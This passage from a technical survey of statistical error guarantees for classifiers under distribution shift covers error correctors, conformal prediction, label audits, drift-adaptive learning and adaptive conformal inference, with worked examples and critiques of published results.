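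The claim about varying frequencies is therefore correct for two classes. For more than two, it is correct only if the corrector rejects errors from every true class at the same rate, or if the mix of true classes among the wrong cases of each answer stays the same.

Developers can repair the guarantee by computing a threshold for each pair of true class and wrong answer. The true class of a new case is unknown, so for each answer the corrector has to use the highest of that answer's thresholds. It then rejects at least the promised share of errors from every class, and so from any mix of classes. Class-wise error bounds rely on the same reasoning, and both methods make it hard to collect enough data when classes are rare. Five classes have 20 such pairs, and a hundred classes have 9,900. A 90% guarantee based on ranks needs at least nine errors for every pair, but good classifiers make some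 errors too rarely for developers to collect nine examples. For those pairs, developers can instead put an upper bound on c(j|k). If the classifier mistakes less than 0.1% of class k for class j, then less than 0.1% of class k can get through with that answer, even if the corrector rejects none of these errors.

The other repair is to weight each labelled error by the importance weight of its true class, as in weighted prediction sets, and to set the threshold using the weighted errors. This requires an estimate of the new class frequencies, and uneven weights can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If 90 of 100 labelled errors come from A and 10 from B, the shift above gives them weights of 1/3 and 7. The 100 errors are then worth only 20 equally weighted ones, by the usual rule of thumb. Still, weighting avoids setting the threshold to suit the hardest class when that class remains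 rare, so it will usually reject fewer correct answers than the threshold-per-pair method.

### Combining the guarantees for different answers

Operators may want one figure for the whole classifier instead of one for each answer. Tyukin and colleagues give formulas for this, but the weights in both are wrong. By the law of total probability, the overall rates are

P(accept | correct) = Σⱼ P(answer j | correct) × P(accept | answer j, correct),

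P(reject | error) = Σⱼ P(answer j | error) × P(reject | answer j, error).

The paper weights each answer j by the probability that the true class is not j, instead of by P(answer j | error). Over K classes, these weights add up to K − 1 instead of 1. With five classes and a 90% rejection guarantee for each answer, the formula gives a lower bound of 360% on a probability.

For correct answers, the paper weights class j by its overall frequency instead of its share of correct answers. These weights add up to 1, so the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the classifier recognises 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The corrector accepts half of the correct answers for the first class and 95% for the second. The paper's formula gives an overall acceptance rate of 72.5% for correct answers, but the true rate is 54.5% because nine in ten correct answers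 belong to the first class.

The theorem doesn't depend on either formula, so the guarantees for separate answers are unaffected. But the correct weights depend on the class frequencies, so the combined figure has to be recomputed whenever those frequencies change. This is true even with two classes, where each separate guarantee holds under label shift.

### Errors among the accepted answers

People who act on accepted answers mostly want to know how many of them are wrong. Neither guarantee answers that directly. If a corrector rejects a share γ of errors and accepts a share v of correct answers, Bayes' rule gives

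odds of error among accepted answers = odds of error before × (1 − γ)/v.

With γ = 90% and v = 85%, the corrector divides the odds of error by 8.5. What remains depends on how often the classifier was right to begin with, which for a given answer is its precision:

| Precision before correction | Share of answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10.5% |
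| 10% | 17.5% | 51% |
| 2% | 11.5% | 85% |

Label shift can cause such falls in precision even when γ and v stay the same. When positives dropped from 10% to 1% of cases, the precision of the 90%/2% detector fell from 83% to 31%. With this corrector added, the share of errors among accepted flags would rise from 2.3% to 20.6%.

The case in the bottom row could arise in practice. Gorban and colleagues cite a report that 98% of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition matches were wrong, along with a reply from statisticians that the figure probably rested on a misunderstanding. If the 98% figure were right, a corrector that caught nine in ten false matches would still leave a list in which most matches were wrong.

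With two classes, the operator can at least detect this without labels. The share of accepted answers is a weighted average of v and 1 − γ, with the precision as the weight on v. In this example, precision is (share accepted − 0.10)/0.75, so an acceptance rate of 47.5% implies a precision of 50%. The same calculation recovers the share of positives from a flag rate, and both uses fail if the cases within a class have changed.

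### The pottery experiment

Tyukin and colleagues tested their correctors on photographs of broken Roman tableware, which archaeologists sort into standard forms. Their network classified fragments into five forms, Dr27, Dr33, Dr35, Dr37 and Dr38. They trained it first on simulated images and then on 35,255 photographs of real fragments, of which 40% were Dr37 and only 2% each were Dr35 and Dr38. The resulting classifier was strongly biased towards Dr37, and about 58% of its answers on 887 test photographs were wrong. It correctly classified 95% of the Dr37 fragments but only 8% of the Dr33 ones.

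For the correctors, the group used another 3,540 photographs of real fragments. They took 512 internal signals from the network, reduced them to 14 numbers that retained 99.87% of the variance, and computed a Fisher discriminant for each answer. Fourteen dimensions are far too few for the 2018 uniform-cube formula to give a useful bound, so the group needed a theorem that works in any dimension.

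The table groups the test results by the network's answer. The precision before correction was calculated from the published counts and is approximate for some forms.

| Answer | Test cases | Accepted | Errors accepted | Upper bound on errors accepted | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr27 | 207 | 47 | 12% | 19% | 64% | 81% |
| Dr33 | 31 | 16 | 31% | 43% | 48% | 69% |
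| Dr35 | 28 | 20 | 58% | 39% | 57% | 65% |
| Dr37 | 569 | 32 | 4% | 9% | 30% | 47% |
| Dr38 | 52 | 42 | 73% | 46% | 71% | 74% |

The correctors reduced the error rate from 58% among all answers to 31% among the accepted ones, but they rejected 730 of the 887 answers, including about 70% of the correct ones. An archaeologist using the corrected system would therefore get answers for fewer than one in five fragments. This may be roughly what a good corrector should do with a classifier this weak, but a stronger classifier would have been a better test of the correctors' usefulness.

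Precision is higher after correction than before for all five answers, including Dr37, which the paper reports as getting worse. The paper compares "conditional recall" after correction with the network's ordinary recall, and for Dr37 finds a fall from 0.95 on the test set to 0.47. But what it calls conditional recall is precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of each form's fragments that the network recognises, so the two figures are not comparable.

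For Dr35 and Dr38, however, the correctors accepted a share of test errors well above the theoretical upper bound. Tyukin and colleagues think this likely reflects the small sample, since the test set had only 12 errors where the classifier answered Dr35 and 15 where it answered Dr38. That is plausible for Dr35. If the true rate were exactly at the bound, the correctors would accept 7 or more of 12 errors about 14% of the time. For Dr38, the chance of accepting 11 or more of 15 is only about 3%.

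Other explanations are also plausible. The theorem requires developers to choose the projections without looking at the corrector's training data. The group acknowledges using the same data to choose the projections and train the corrector, because it had too few labelled photographs. A projection fitted to particular errors tends to separate those errors better than new ones, so the bounds are too optimistic, especially when errors are few. The class frequencies also differed between the two data sets. Dr35 made up 9% of the corrector's training photographs and 16% of the test photographs, while Dr38 went from 15% to 20%. With five classes, this difference alone can change the rejection rates.

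The training figures don't quite fit the algorithm either. By construction, a corrector can accept at most a fraction 1 − Δ of its training errors. The stated Δ for Dr38 was 0.7778, so its corrector should have accepted at most 10 of the 45 training errors, but the paper reports 18. The counts for the other four answers also exceed their limits, by 2 to 9 errors. Either the experiment did not use the published algorithm's thresholds, or some of the reported figures are wrong.

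The developers could have satisfied the theorem's conditions by fitting the projections on half of the photographs and setting the thresholds on the other half. That would have left only about half of the 45 errors for setting the thresholds, but the rank argument makes up for the loss. With 22 errors and the same Δ, it gives a guaranteed average rejection rate for Dr38 of 18/23, or 78%, while the theorem gives 54% with all 45. A guarantee for each pair of true form and answer would have been harder to get, because the errors with the answers Dr33, Dr35 and Dr38 average only 11 to 16 per pair, even before any split.

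### Replacing a corrector after a change within a class

Re-weighting does not help when p(x|y) changes, as with a new scanner. In the journal abstract, Tyukin and colleagues note that operators can then update, remove or replace correctors without retraining the classifier. This is probably the method's main practical advantage, though replacing a single corrector may not be enough. If fragments of one form start to look different, the corrector for that form may accept a different share of correct answers, and the corrector for any other form the classifier mistakes them for may reject a different share of errors.

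To replace a corrector, the operator collects new cases that received the answer it checks, has someone label them, and repeats the four steps. The number of labels needed depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If its precision for that answer is 90%, finding 100 errors takes about 1,000 labelled answers. A rank-based 90% guarantee needs only nine errors, or about 90 labelled answers, but the actual rejection rate then varies as widely as the coverage of a prediction set calibrated on nine cases.

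The operator can keep the old projection and use every new label to set the threshold. The old projection was fitted to old data, so it is independent of the new labels, as the theorem requires. If it no longer separates errors from correct answers, the rejection guarantee still holds, but the corrector will reject many correct answers. The operator will see this immediately in the new labels and can then decide whether to collect enough data to fit a better projection.

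Until the new labels arrive, neither of the old guarantees applies. Removing the corrector restores all the original classifier's errors. Rejecting every answer of the affected kind is safer if people can handle the extra cases. Some methods instead adjust the threshold with each new label and guarantee a long-run error rate.

### Language models

Large language models are expensive to retrain, so a cheap external check is attractive. The journal article's second application is moderating their responses, again without retraining or fine-tuning them. Other researchers have since tried similar devices. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that reads a language model's internal signals and flags probable mistakes. The network was trained only on plain sums but also worked on school word problems. Of 200 flags, 178 marked real errors.

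The same experiment suggests why it makes sense to reject flagged answers without asking the model to correct them. When the researchers asked the model to reconsider the flagged steps, the best of five wordings fixed only 21 of the 178 errors, though it left all 22 wrongly flagged steps correct. The detector was far better at finding errors than the model was at repairing them, so most of the benefit would come from sending flagged answers to someone else. However, these are measured counts, with no bound on how many errors the detector would miss elsewhere.

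Guarantees for language models mostly use conformal methods. Lin, Li and colleagues note in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) that the standard methods fail when the domain changes. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues aim to keep a guarantee on how factual the answers are when the questions change over time, a form of covariate shift.

For a corrector, open-ended answers are more like a many-class problem than a two-class one. Each answer may be simply right or wrong, but wrong answers include arithmetic mistakes, invented references and outdated facts, and a corrector may catch some kinds far more often than others. If users start asking for more references, the mix of errors changes and so does the overall rejection rate, even if the model and the corrector handle each kind of question as before.

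## What unlabelled data cannot reveal when the classes themselves change

When a new scanner produced extra false alarms, the label-shift formula counted them as extra positives. To bound the error rate, any method needs either deployment labels or an assumption about how the classes may have changed, so a better formula alone would not have solved the problem.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

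Suppose a detector flags card payments that follow pattern A. In the source data, these payments were always fraud, and all others, including those that followed pattern B, were genuine. Of 10,000 deployment payments, 1,000 follow pattern A, 1,000 follow pattern B and 8,000 follow neither, the same shares as in the source data. These shares are consistent with nothing having changed, in which case the detector makes no errors. They are also consistent with fraudsters having moved to pattern B and honest customers having taken up pattern A, in which case the detector misclassifies 2,000 payments, an error rate of 20%.

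A method without deployment labels has the same data in both worlds, so it computes the same bound in both. To hold in the second world, the bound must be at least 20%, which is far too high for the first. Randomising the method doesn't help, because its bounds would still have the same distribution in both worlds. A larger sample doesn't help either, and nor does knowing the class frequencies, since 10% of payments are fraud in both worlds. In another possible world every answer is wrong, so without any assumption the only safe bound is 100%.

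*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions a learner needs if it has labelled source data and unlabelled deployment data. Assuming that the inputs have similar distributions is not enough, because the payments have identical distributions in both data sets and the detector can still fail. Nor is it enough to assume that some single classifier has a low error rate on both data sets. If 2,000 deployment payments follow a new pattern C, one rule classifies every payment correctly if those 2,000 are all fraud, and a different rule does so if they are all genuine. The learner can't tell which rule is right, because the source data contain no examples of C.

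A popular way of adapting neural networks is to learn features that have the same distribution in both data sets while keeping the source error low. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct a counterexample in which both conditions hold and success is still not guaranteed. The payments example is another, since both conditions hold from the start. But unlabelled data can help a great deal under stronger assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which most of the data a learner needs can be unlabelled.

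### The cost for prediction sets

A prediction set that lists every class always contains the true one, so valid coverage is possible without labels, but the sets may be useless. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that label-free sets with valid coverage for every class in all possible worlds must be larger than necessary in some of those worlds.

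Suppose 10% of cases certainly belong to class c. Another 10% look different, and either all of them belong to c or none do. If they all do, they make up half of the class, so 90% coverage of c requires including c in the prediction set for at least 80% of them. If none do, including c that often is unnecessary and makes the average set 0.08 classes larger. The proof holds even with unlimited source data and unlabelled data. It does not apply under label shift or covariate shift, because each of those assumptions rules out at least one of the two possibilities.

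A worst-case proof doesn't show how often real changes cause trouble, so Han and colleagues also ran experiments. They calibrated prediction sets on source data for 90% coverage, first with one threshold for all classes and then with one per class. The table gives the results after each shift, with the single threshold first:

| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Coverage in the weakest tenth of classes | Average set size |
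|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded body movements, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Recorded body movements, new sensor | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Small photographs, added noise | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

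Under label shift, the class-wise thresholds would have given at least 90% coverage in every class, but they did not do so in any of these experiments. With the new sensor, they made almost no difference. On the photographs of 345 kinds of object, they nearly tripled the set size and lowered coverage in the weakest tenth of classes. Overall coverage was also a poor warning sign. In the move from clip art to photographs, the single threshold gave 98% coverage overall but only 19% in the worst class.

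### Assuming that each class moves only a little

One way around the impossibility is to assume a limit on how far the inputs within each class can move. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, measure this movement with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the cases in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Slightly changing the brightness of every image, for example, gives a small distance. They also assume that the class frequencies stay the same.

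Their starting point is pseudo-calibration, which treats the classifier's own answers on unlabelled deployment cases as the true classes and computes the conformal threshold from them. For a target of 1 − α, they prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ℓ − Lρ.

ρ is the Wasserstein distance averaged over the classes. The classifier's margin is its score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, and L limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes. In the source loss ℓ, each wrong answer counts as 1 and each right answer with a margin below 1 counts as a fraction. If the target coverage is 80%, the source loss is 15% and Lρ is 10 percentage points, the guaranteed coverage is 55%.

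Plain pseudo-calibration sets its threshold using only the classes that the classifier ranks first. This threshold is too strict for any other class, so each prediction set contains either the classifier's answer or nothing. In effect, the method accepts about 80% of the answers and abstains on the rest. Its coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy.

To get larger sets, Siahkali and colleagues replace the classifier's answer with a random class wherever the classifier is too uncertain, using a cut-off that they tune on source data. Random classes usually fit badly, which raises the threshold. They prove that this never lowers coverage compared with the plain version, but not that coverage reaches the target. In their main experiments, they distorted images to different degrees and aimed for 80% coverage. The table shows four of the nine settings, with average set sizes in brackets:

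| Data and shift | Source calibration | Plain pseudo-calibration | With random classes | Calibration with deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, strong | 23.9% | 33.4% | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| Photographs, 10 classes, medium | 51.5% | 49.5% | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| Photographs, 10 classes, strong | 30.0% | 29.1% | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| Photographs, 100 classes, mild | 75.4% | 42.0% | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |

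The version with random classes fell short of 80% coverage in three of the nine settings and exceeded it by 6 to 13 points in the others. On corrupted photographs with 1,000 possible classes and a target of 90%, it reached 99% coverage by listing 508 classes on average. Randomising usually adds about 20 points of coverage. In some cases, though, the set contains the classifier's answer but not the true class. These made up 47% of the strongly distorted digits, and nobody could have known that without labels.

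An operator can only partly check the assumption. They can measure ℓ on source data and calculate a limit for L from the network, but ρ has to come from outside knowledge, such as the physical limits of a sensor. If the class frequencies are unchanged, the inputs as a whole can't have moved further than ρ, so an operator can use unlabelled data to show that an assumed ρ is too small, but not that it is large enough. In the payments example, the inputs as a whole have not moved at all, even though the two patterns have swapped classes. Siahkali and colleagues could estimate ρ for their experiments because they made the distortions themselves and had each image before and after.

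### Training a second classifier to disagree

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, restrict what the true labels could be in another way. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment data. The critic is deliberately simple, a linear function of the original network's internal features or of its final outputs.

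The disagreement discrepancy, Δ, is the share of deployment cases on which the two classifiers disagree minus the share of source cases on which they do. If the critic's answers were the true classes, the original's error rate would have risen by exactly Δ. The method assumes that the real rise is no larger. With n held-out source cases and m held-out deployment cases, the deployment error rate then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

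R_q ≤ R̂_p + Δ̂ + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / 2nm ).

Suppose the original is wrong on 5% of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source cases and 12% of deployment cases. With 10,000 cases of each kind and δ = 5%, the bound is 5% + 10% + 2.7%, or 17.7%.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image benchmarks with δ = 1%. For networks trained in ordinary ways, the bound from a critic built on the final outputs held for 98.9% of the shifts and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The bound from a critic with access to the internal features always held, but was off by 28 points. Four earlier methods that estimate the error rate without bounding it were off by only 7 to 11 points, but underestimated it for 70% to 88% of the shifts. The bound's record is good for a method without labels, though a margin of 15 points will often be too wide for a decision about deployment.

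The assumption is likely to fail for networks trained to produce features that look alike in the source and deployment data. This similarity makes it hard for any critic to agree with the network on one dataset and disagree on the other, whatever the true classes are. For these networks, the bound from the final outputs held for only 75% of the shifts. In the payments example, the inputs already have the same distribution, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound would be close to zero, even though the error rate in the second world is 20%.

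An operator can confirm the assumption only afterwards, with deployment labels. If the measured error rate is far enough below the bound, the real rise must have been smaller than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm the assumption for 56% of the larger test sets with the internal features and 26% with the final outputs, leaving the rest undecided. They also propose a label-free score based on how easily the critic learns, which correlates with how tight the bound is but gives no guarantee. An operator with enough labels to confirm the assumption can use them to bound the error rate directly.

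### How many labels an audit needs

A one-off audit needs no assumption about how the data have changed. The operator draws deployment cases at random, has someone label them, counts the classifier's errors and applies the same bounds developers use on source data. In the payments example, no amount of unlabelled data could rule out an error rate of 20%, but 14 labelled payments without an error are enough to do so with 95% confidence, because 0.8¹⁴ is 4.4%.

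Suppose the operator expects an error rate of about 5% and wants an upper bound of 7%, two points higher. Hoeffding's inequality requires

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²),

or 3,745 labelled cases. With the exact binomial bound, 480 are enough. If 24 of the 480 answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%. A classifier with a true error rate of 7% would do that well less than 5% of the time, so the upper bound is just under 7%.

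However, 480 labels are only enough if the sample happens to contain no more than 24 errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of that is little better than even. An operator who wants a 90% chance of getting a bound of 7% or lower needs a larger sample:

| Purpose of the audit, at 95% confidence | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 7% if the observed error rate is 5% | 3,745 | 480 |
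| Limits no more than 2 points above or below an observed 5% | 4,612 | 640 |
| 90% chance of an upper bound of 7% or lower if the true rate is 5% | about 5,650 | about 1,200 |

The audited cases have to be drawn at random. Cases labelled because a customer complained or the classifier was uncertain can't be treated as typical. The audit also covers only the overall error rate. If 10% of cases are positive, a sample of 480 contains about 48 positives. Even if the classifier missed only five of them, the exact upper bound on its miss rate would be about 21%.

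### Labels for every class

To restore coverage in each class, the operator can compute a separate threshold from the deployment labels of that class. Han and colleagues give a version that, with probability at least 1 − δ, achieves the target coverage in all K classes at once. For class c with m labelled cases, it sorts the scores of the true class and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

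P( Binomial(m, 1 − α) ≥ k ) ≤ δ/2K.

If no k satisfies this, the threshold is infinite and the class appears in every set. A finite threshold requires at least ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)) labels per class. For 90% coverage and δ = 5%, the minimum is 42 labels per class with two classes, 74 with 60 classes and 91 with 345.

These numbers only make the thresholds finite. If the operator also wants sets that are not much larger than necessary, coverage shouldn't be far above the target. To keep it between 90% and 95% in all of 60 classes takes about 1,200 labels per class, or 72,000 altogether. (The simpler Hoeffding formula in the paper would give about 6,200 per class.)

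The number of labels can't be reduced much in the worst case. Han and colleagues prove that any method that fixes the number of labels for each class in advance needs a total at least proportional to K ln(K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the largest acceptable error in any threshold. The audit achieves the same rate, so only the constant factor could be improved. The proof arranges the classes in pairs, each with a hidden switch that exchanges the score distributions of its two classes. Getting every threshold right would reveal the setting of every switch. The chance of misjudging one switch falls exponentially with the number of labels for its pair, so keeping the chance of any mistake low across K/2 pairs requires a number of labels per pair that grows with ln K. The proof doesn't cover methods that decide as they go which class to label next, so those might do better.

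Labelling cases at random requires more labels, because most of them go to common classes. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew 31,395 labelled cases, an average of 91 per class. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

They also varied the number of deployment labels for the 60 kinds of body movement. With 19 labels per class, ordinary class-wise thresholds gave 75.7% coverage in the weakest tenth of classes, less than the 79.3% from thresholds based on source data alone. The class-wise thresholds became the better choice at about 42 labels per class. The stricter audit needed at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 altogether, to produce finite thresholds. Its prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones at 79 labels per class and still more than twice as large at 149.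 With many classes and few labels, a guarantee for every class at once is probably impractical.

### Audited conformal prediction

A smaller budget can go towards finding the cases on which the classifier is unreliable. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, train a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the existing classifier's answer is right. This resembles an error corrector, but the output is a larger prediction set instead of a rejection. The procedure has three steps:

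1. Split the labelled deployment cases at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, record whether each of the classifier's answers was right, and train the audit model to predict this from the input and from signals such as the classifier's confidence.
3. On the second part, compute conformal thresholds that take the audit model's output into account.

The simplest version, for two classes, replaces the classifier's probabilities with the audit model's. If the classifier answers "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for tumour and 30% for no tumour. Ordinary split conformal prediction then gives its usual guarantee of average coverage. The guarantee holds however much the deployment data differ from the source data, as long as the deployment data don't change again after the labelling.

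A second version groups cases by the audit model's output and guarantees the target coverage in each group, for example among cases where the predicted chance of a right answer is at most 70%. What the operator really cares about is the group where the true chance is at most 70%. For that group, coverage can fall below the target by up to

(1 + α) × (share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group) / (share of cases in the true group).

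Consider a 90% target where the truly unreliable cases make up 10% of all cases and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases. The guarantee for the truly unreliable cases could then fall 22 points short, to 68%. The operator can't calculate this shortfall because the true chances are unknown.

Zhou and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with five classes, using 200 to 5,000 deployment labels, and on tissue images and small photographs, using 200 to 2,000. In the basic set-up, 10% of the deployment cases came from a changed distribution. All methods, including ordinary conformal prediction with the old classifier, reached 90% overall coverage because they calibrated on deployment labels. But the sets from ordinary conformal prediction had too little coverage in cases where the classifier was least reliable. The audit model raised coverage in those cases and kept the average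 set small. Retraining the classifier on the same labels also helped with these cases in the artificial data, but produced much larger sets, especially when labels were few.

An operator who needs only average coverage therefore doesn't need an audit model. A new threshold is enough, and all the labels can be used to set it. The audit model is useful when failures are concentrated in a minority of cases, as they would be if one hospital in ten used a different scanner. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it depends on a good audit model, which is hard to train from very few labels when some must be kept for calibration.

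## Keeping a guarantee up to date as labels arrive

An audit with new labels is valid only until the data change again, but many systems receive labels continuously. A bank usually learns within weeks which payments were fraudulent, and a power company learns each day how much electricity its customers used. The operator can use these labels to keep re-estimating the error rate, retrain the classifier, or adjust a threshold after every case.

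### How many recent cases to use

The simplest method is to count the errors on the last m labelled cases. The choice of m involves the same trade-off between noise and lag as estimating class frequencies without labels. The sampling error is roughly 1/√m. If the error rate can change by at most Δ per case, the oldest case in the window is out of date by at most mΔ. The sum

1/√m + mΔ

is smallest at m = (2Δ)^(−2/3), where it equals 1.5 × (2Δ)^(1/3).

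Suppose Δ is 0.0001, so the error rate can rise by one percentage point every 100 cases. The best window is then about 290 cases, and the sum is 8.8 percentage points. A window of 50 cases would give a sum of 14.6 points, and a window of 2,000 cases would give 22 points. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long and the sum half as large.

Hoeffding's inequality turns this rough calculation into a guarantee, because it also holds for independent cases from different distributions. It bounds the average error rate over the window, and the current error rate exceeds that average by at most (m + 1)Δ/2. With 95% confidence and Δ = 0.0001, the best window is about 530 cases and the total margin is 8 percentage points. The operator has to choose m before looking at the errors and must know a limit on Δ from some other source. A sudden jump exceeds that limit,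 and the window then mixes cases from before and after the jump until m new labels have arrived.

### Bounds for a classifier that keeps learning

Retraining on a window of recent cases involves a similar trade-off. In *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015) study a model in which inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and a rule from a known family determines each true class without noise. The rule may change at each step, but consecutive rules disagree on at most a share Δ of inputs. They measure the family's complexity by its VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way.

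For a classifier trained on the last m cases, the sampling error is of order d log(m/d)/m, and the error from staleness is again of order mΔ. The sampling error falls faster than 1/√m because the labels contain no noise. With the best choice of m, the error rate at each step is at most a multiple of √(dΔ log(1/Δ)). An older lower bound that Hanneke and colleagues cite shows that, for linear rules among others, this rate could be improved by little more than the logarithmic factor.

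Choosing that window requires knowing Δ. Hanneke and colleagues' main advance here is an algorithm that works without Δ and allows the rate of drift to vary. At each step, it looks for the longest window for which some rule in the family makes very few mistakes, both over the whole window and over every shorter recent stretch. If no rule fits a window that well, the true rule has probably changed, so the window is too long. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error rate is within a constant factor of what the best window would give, plus a term that depends on δ.

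The bound is too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee because the proof multiplies the sampling error by a constant of at least 324. For d = 10, δ = 5% and 10,000 past cases that the current rule still fits almost perfectly, the bound is above 200%. The result therefore shows only how the error scales with the drift.

The assumptions are also strict. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, every rule would make more mistakes as the window grew, so the algorithm would keep its window short even without drift. The assumption of a fixed input distribution excludes label shift, which normally changes how common each input is.

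Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022), in *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, give a bound that an operator can compute at every step. Their adaptive minimax risk classifier (AMRC) updates itself in three stages:

1. Estimate each class's frequency from the most recent labels, and track the average of every feature within each class. The tracker is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for following moving objects, which also estimates the uncertainty of each average.
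2. Consider every distribution whose averages lie within a margin of these estimates.
3. Choose the classification rule with the lowest worst-case error rate over those distributions. That worst-case rate is the bound.

Because AMRC tracks each average separately, it can adapt quickly to a change in one class without discarding useful information about the others. This made a large difference on some data sets. On the Shuttle data set, AMRC's error rate was 10.6%, compared with 70.4% for a version that adapted all averages at the same speed. On the German data set, the two versions had almost equal error rates.

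The bound holds if every true average lies within its margin. Otherwise it needs a correction that depends on the unknown true averages. In the experiments, the margins were one standard deviation wide, and a two-class problem had 800 averages. If the estimation errors were roughly normal, about a third of the averages would lie outside their margins, so the guarantee would almost never be exact.

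Álvarez and colleagues report that the uncorrected bound was close to the true error rate at each step on synthetic data, where they could calculate that rate. They could not do so on two real data sets, but there a bound on the total number of mistakes was close to the actual count. This second bound includes an allowance for chance of √(2T ln(1/δ)) mistakes, which is 2.4 percentage points for T = 10,000 cases and δ = 5%.

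Both bounds apply to a rule that picks its answer at random according to the class probabilities it has computed. The deterministic version, which always picks the most likely class, had the lowest or joint lowest error rate on 9 of 12 benchmark data sets, but its error bound is twice as large. Its error rate was about 30% or higher on most of these data sets, so a doubled bound is not useful for a two-class problem.

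Sometimes the data fall into periods, such as months, with many labels from past periods and few from the current one. Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Theory and Algorithm for Batch Distribution Drift Problems*, weight each past period according to its discrepancy from the current one. The discrepancy is the largest increase in average loss, from the past period to the current one, among the classifiers under consideration. Their bound adds the weighted average discrepancy to a sampling margin that depends on the effective number of cases, calculated as for weighted prediction sets.

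If a fixed classifier has 100 labels from this month and 10,000 from last month, the new labels alone give a margin of 12.2 points at 95% confidence. If the discrepancy is known to be at most 3 points, the old labels give a total margin of 4.2 points. But for a fixed classifier, the discrepancy is the rise in its error rate, and estimating that rise from the 100 new labels brings back the 12-point uncertainty. Re-weighting is therefore more useful for training a better classifier than for certifying an existing one. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues learns the weights and the classifier together.

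### Adaptive conformal inference

All of these bounds assume something about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume nothing. Their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), starts from split conformal prediction and adjusts the error level α_t used for the next prediction set:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true class and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives larger sets. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

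The proof has two parts. First, the level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the prediction set lists every class, so it can't miss and the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Second, adding up the updates over T cases gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of misses).

Since the left-hand side is limited, so is the gap between the actual and the permitted number of misses. Dividing by γT gives

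|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 0.1, the observed error rate is within 0.018 of the target after 10,000 cases, but only within 0.18 after 1,000 cases, which is too loose to be useful.

That limit covers both too many and too few misses, and it is large mainly because it allows for too few. The same sum gives a tighter limit on too many. At any time, the number of misses can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 21 in this example, so after 10,000 cases there can be at most 1,021 misses. This holds with certainty for any sequence of data and any classifier, as long as every label arrives before the next prediction.

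### Coverage now, in each class and with useful sets

The limit of 21 extra misses applies only when counting from the start. After a long run of easy cases, the level may be close to 1, and it then takes many misses to bring it down. Any later stretch can therefore have up to 202 extra misses. If they all fall within 1,000 cases, the error rate for that stretch is 30% instead of 10%. This is an extreme case, because reaching such a high level from 0.1 would take about 1,800 hits in a row.

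A more typical change causes fewer misses. Suppose new data raise the error rate at the current level of 0.1 to 40%, and lowering the level to 0.02 would bring the error rate back to 10%. Moving the level by 0.08 takes about 16 extra misses on average. If the error rate depends linearly on the level, the excess error rate halves about every 37 cases. A larger step would speed up recovery but make the level fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

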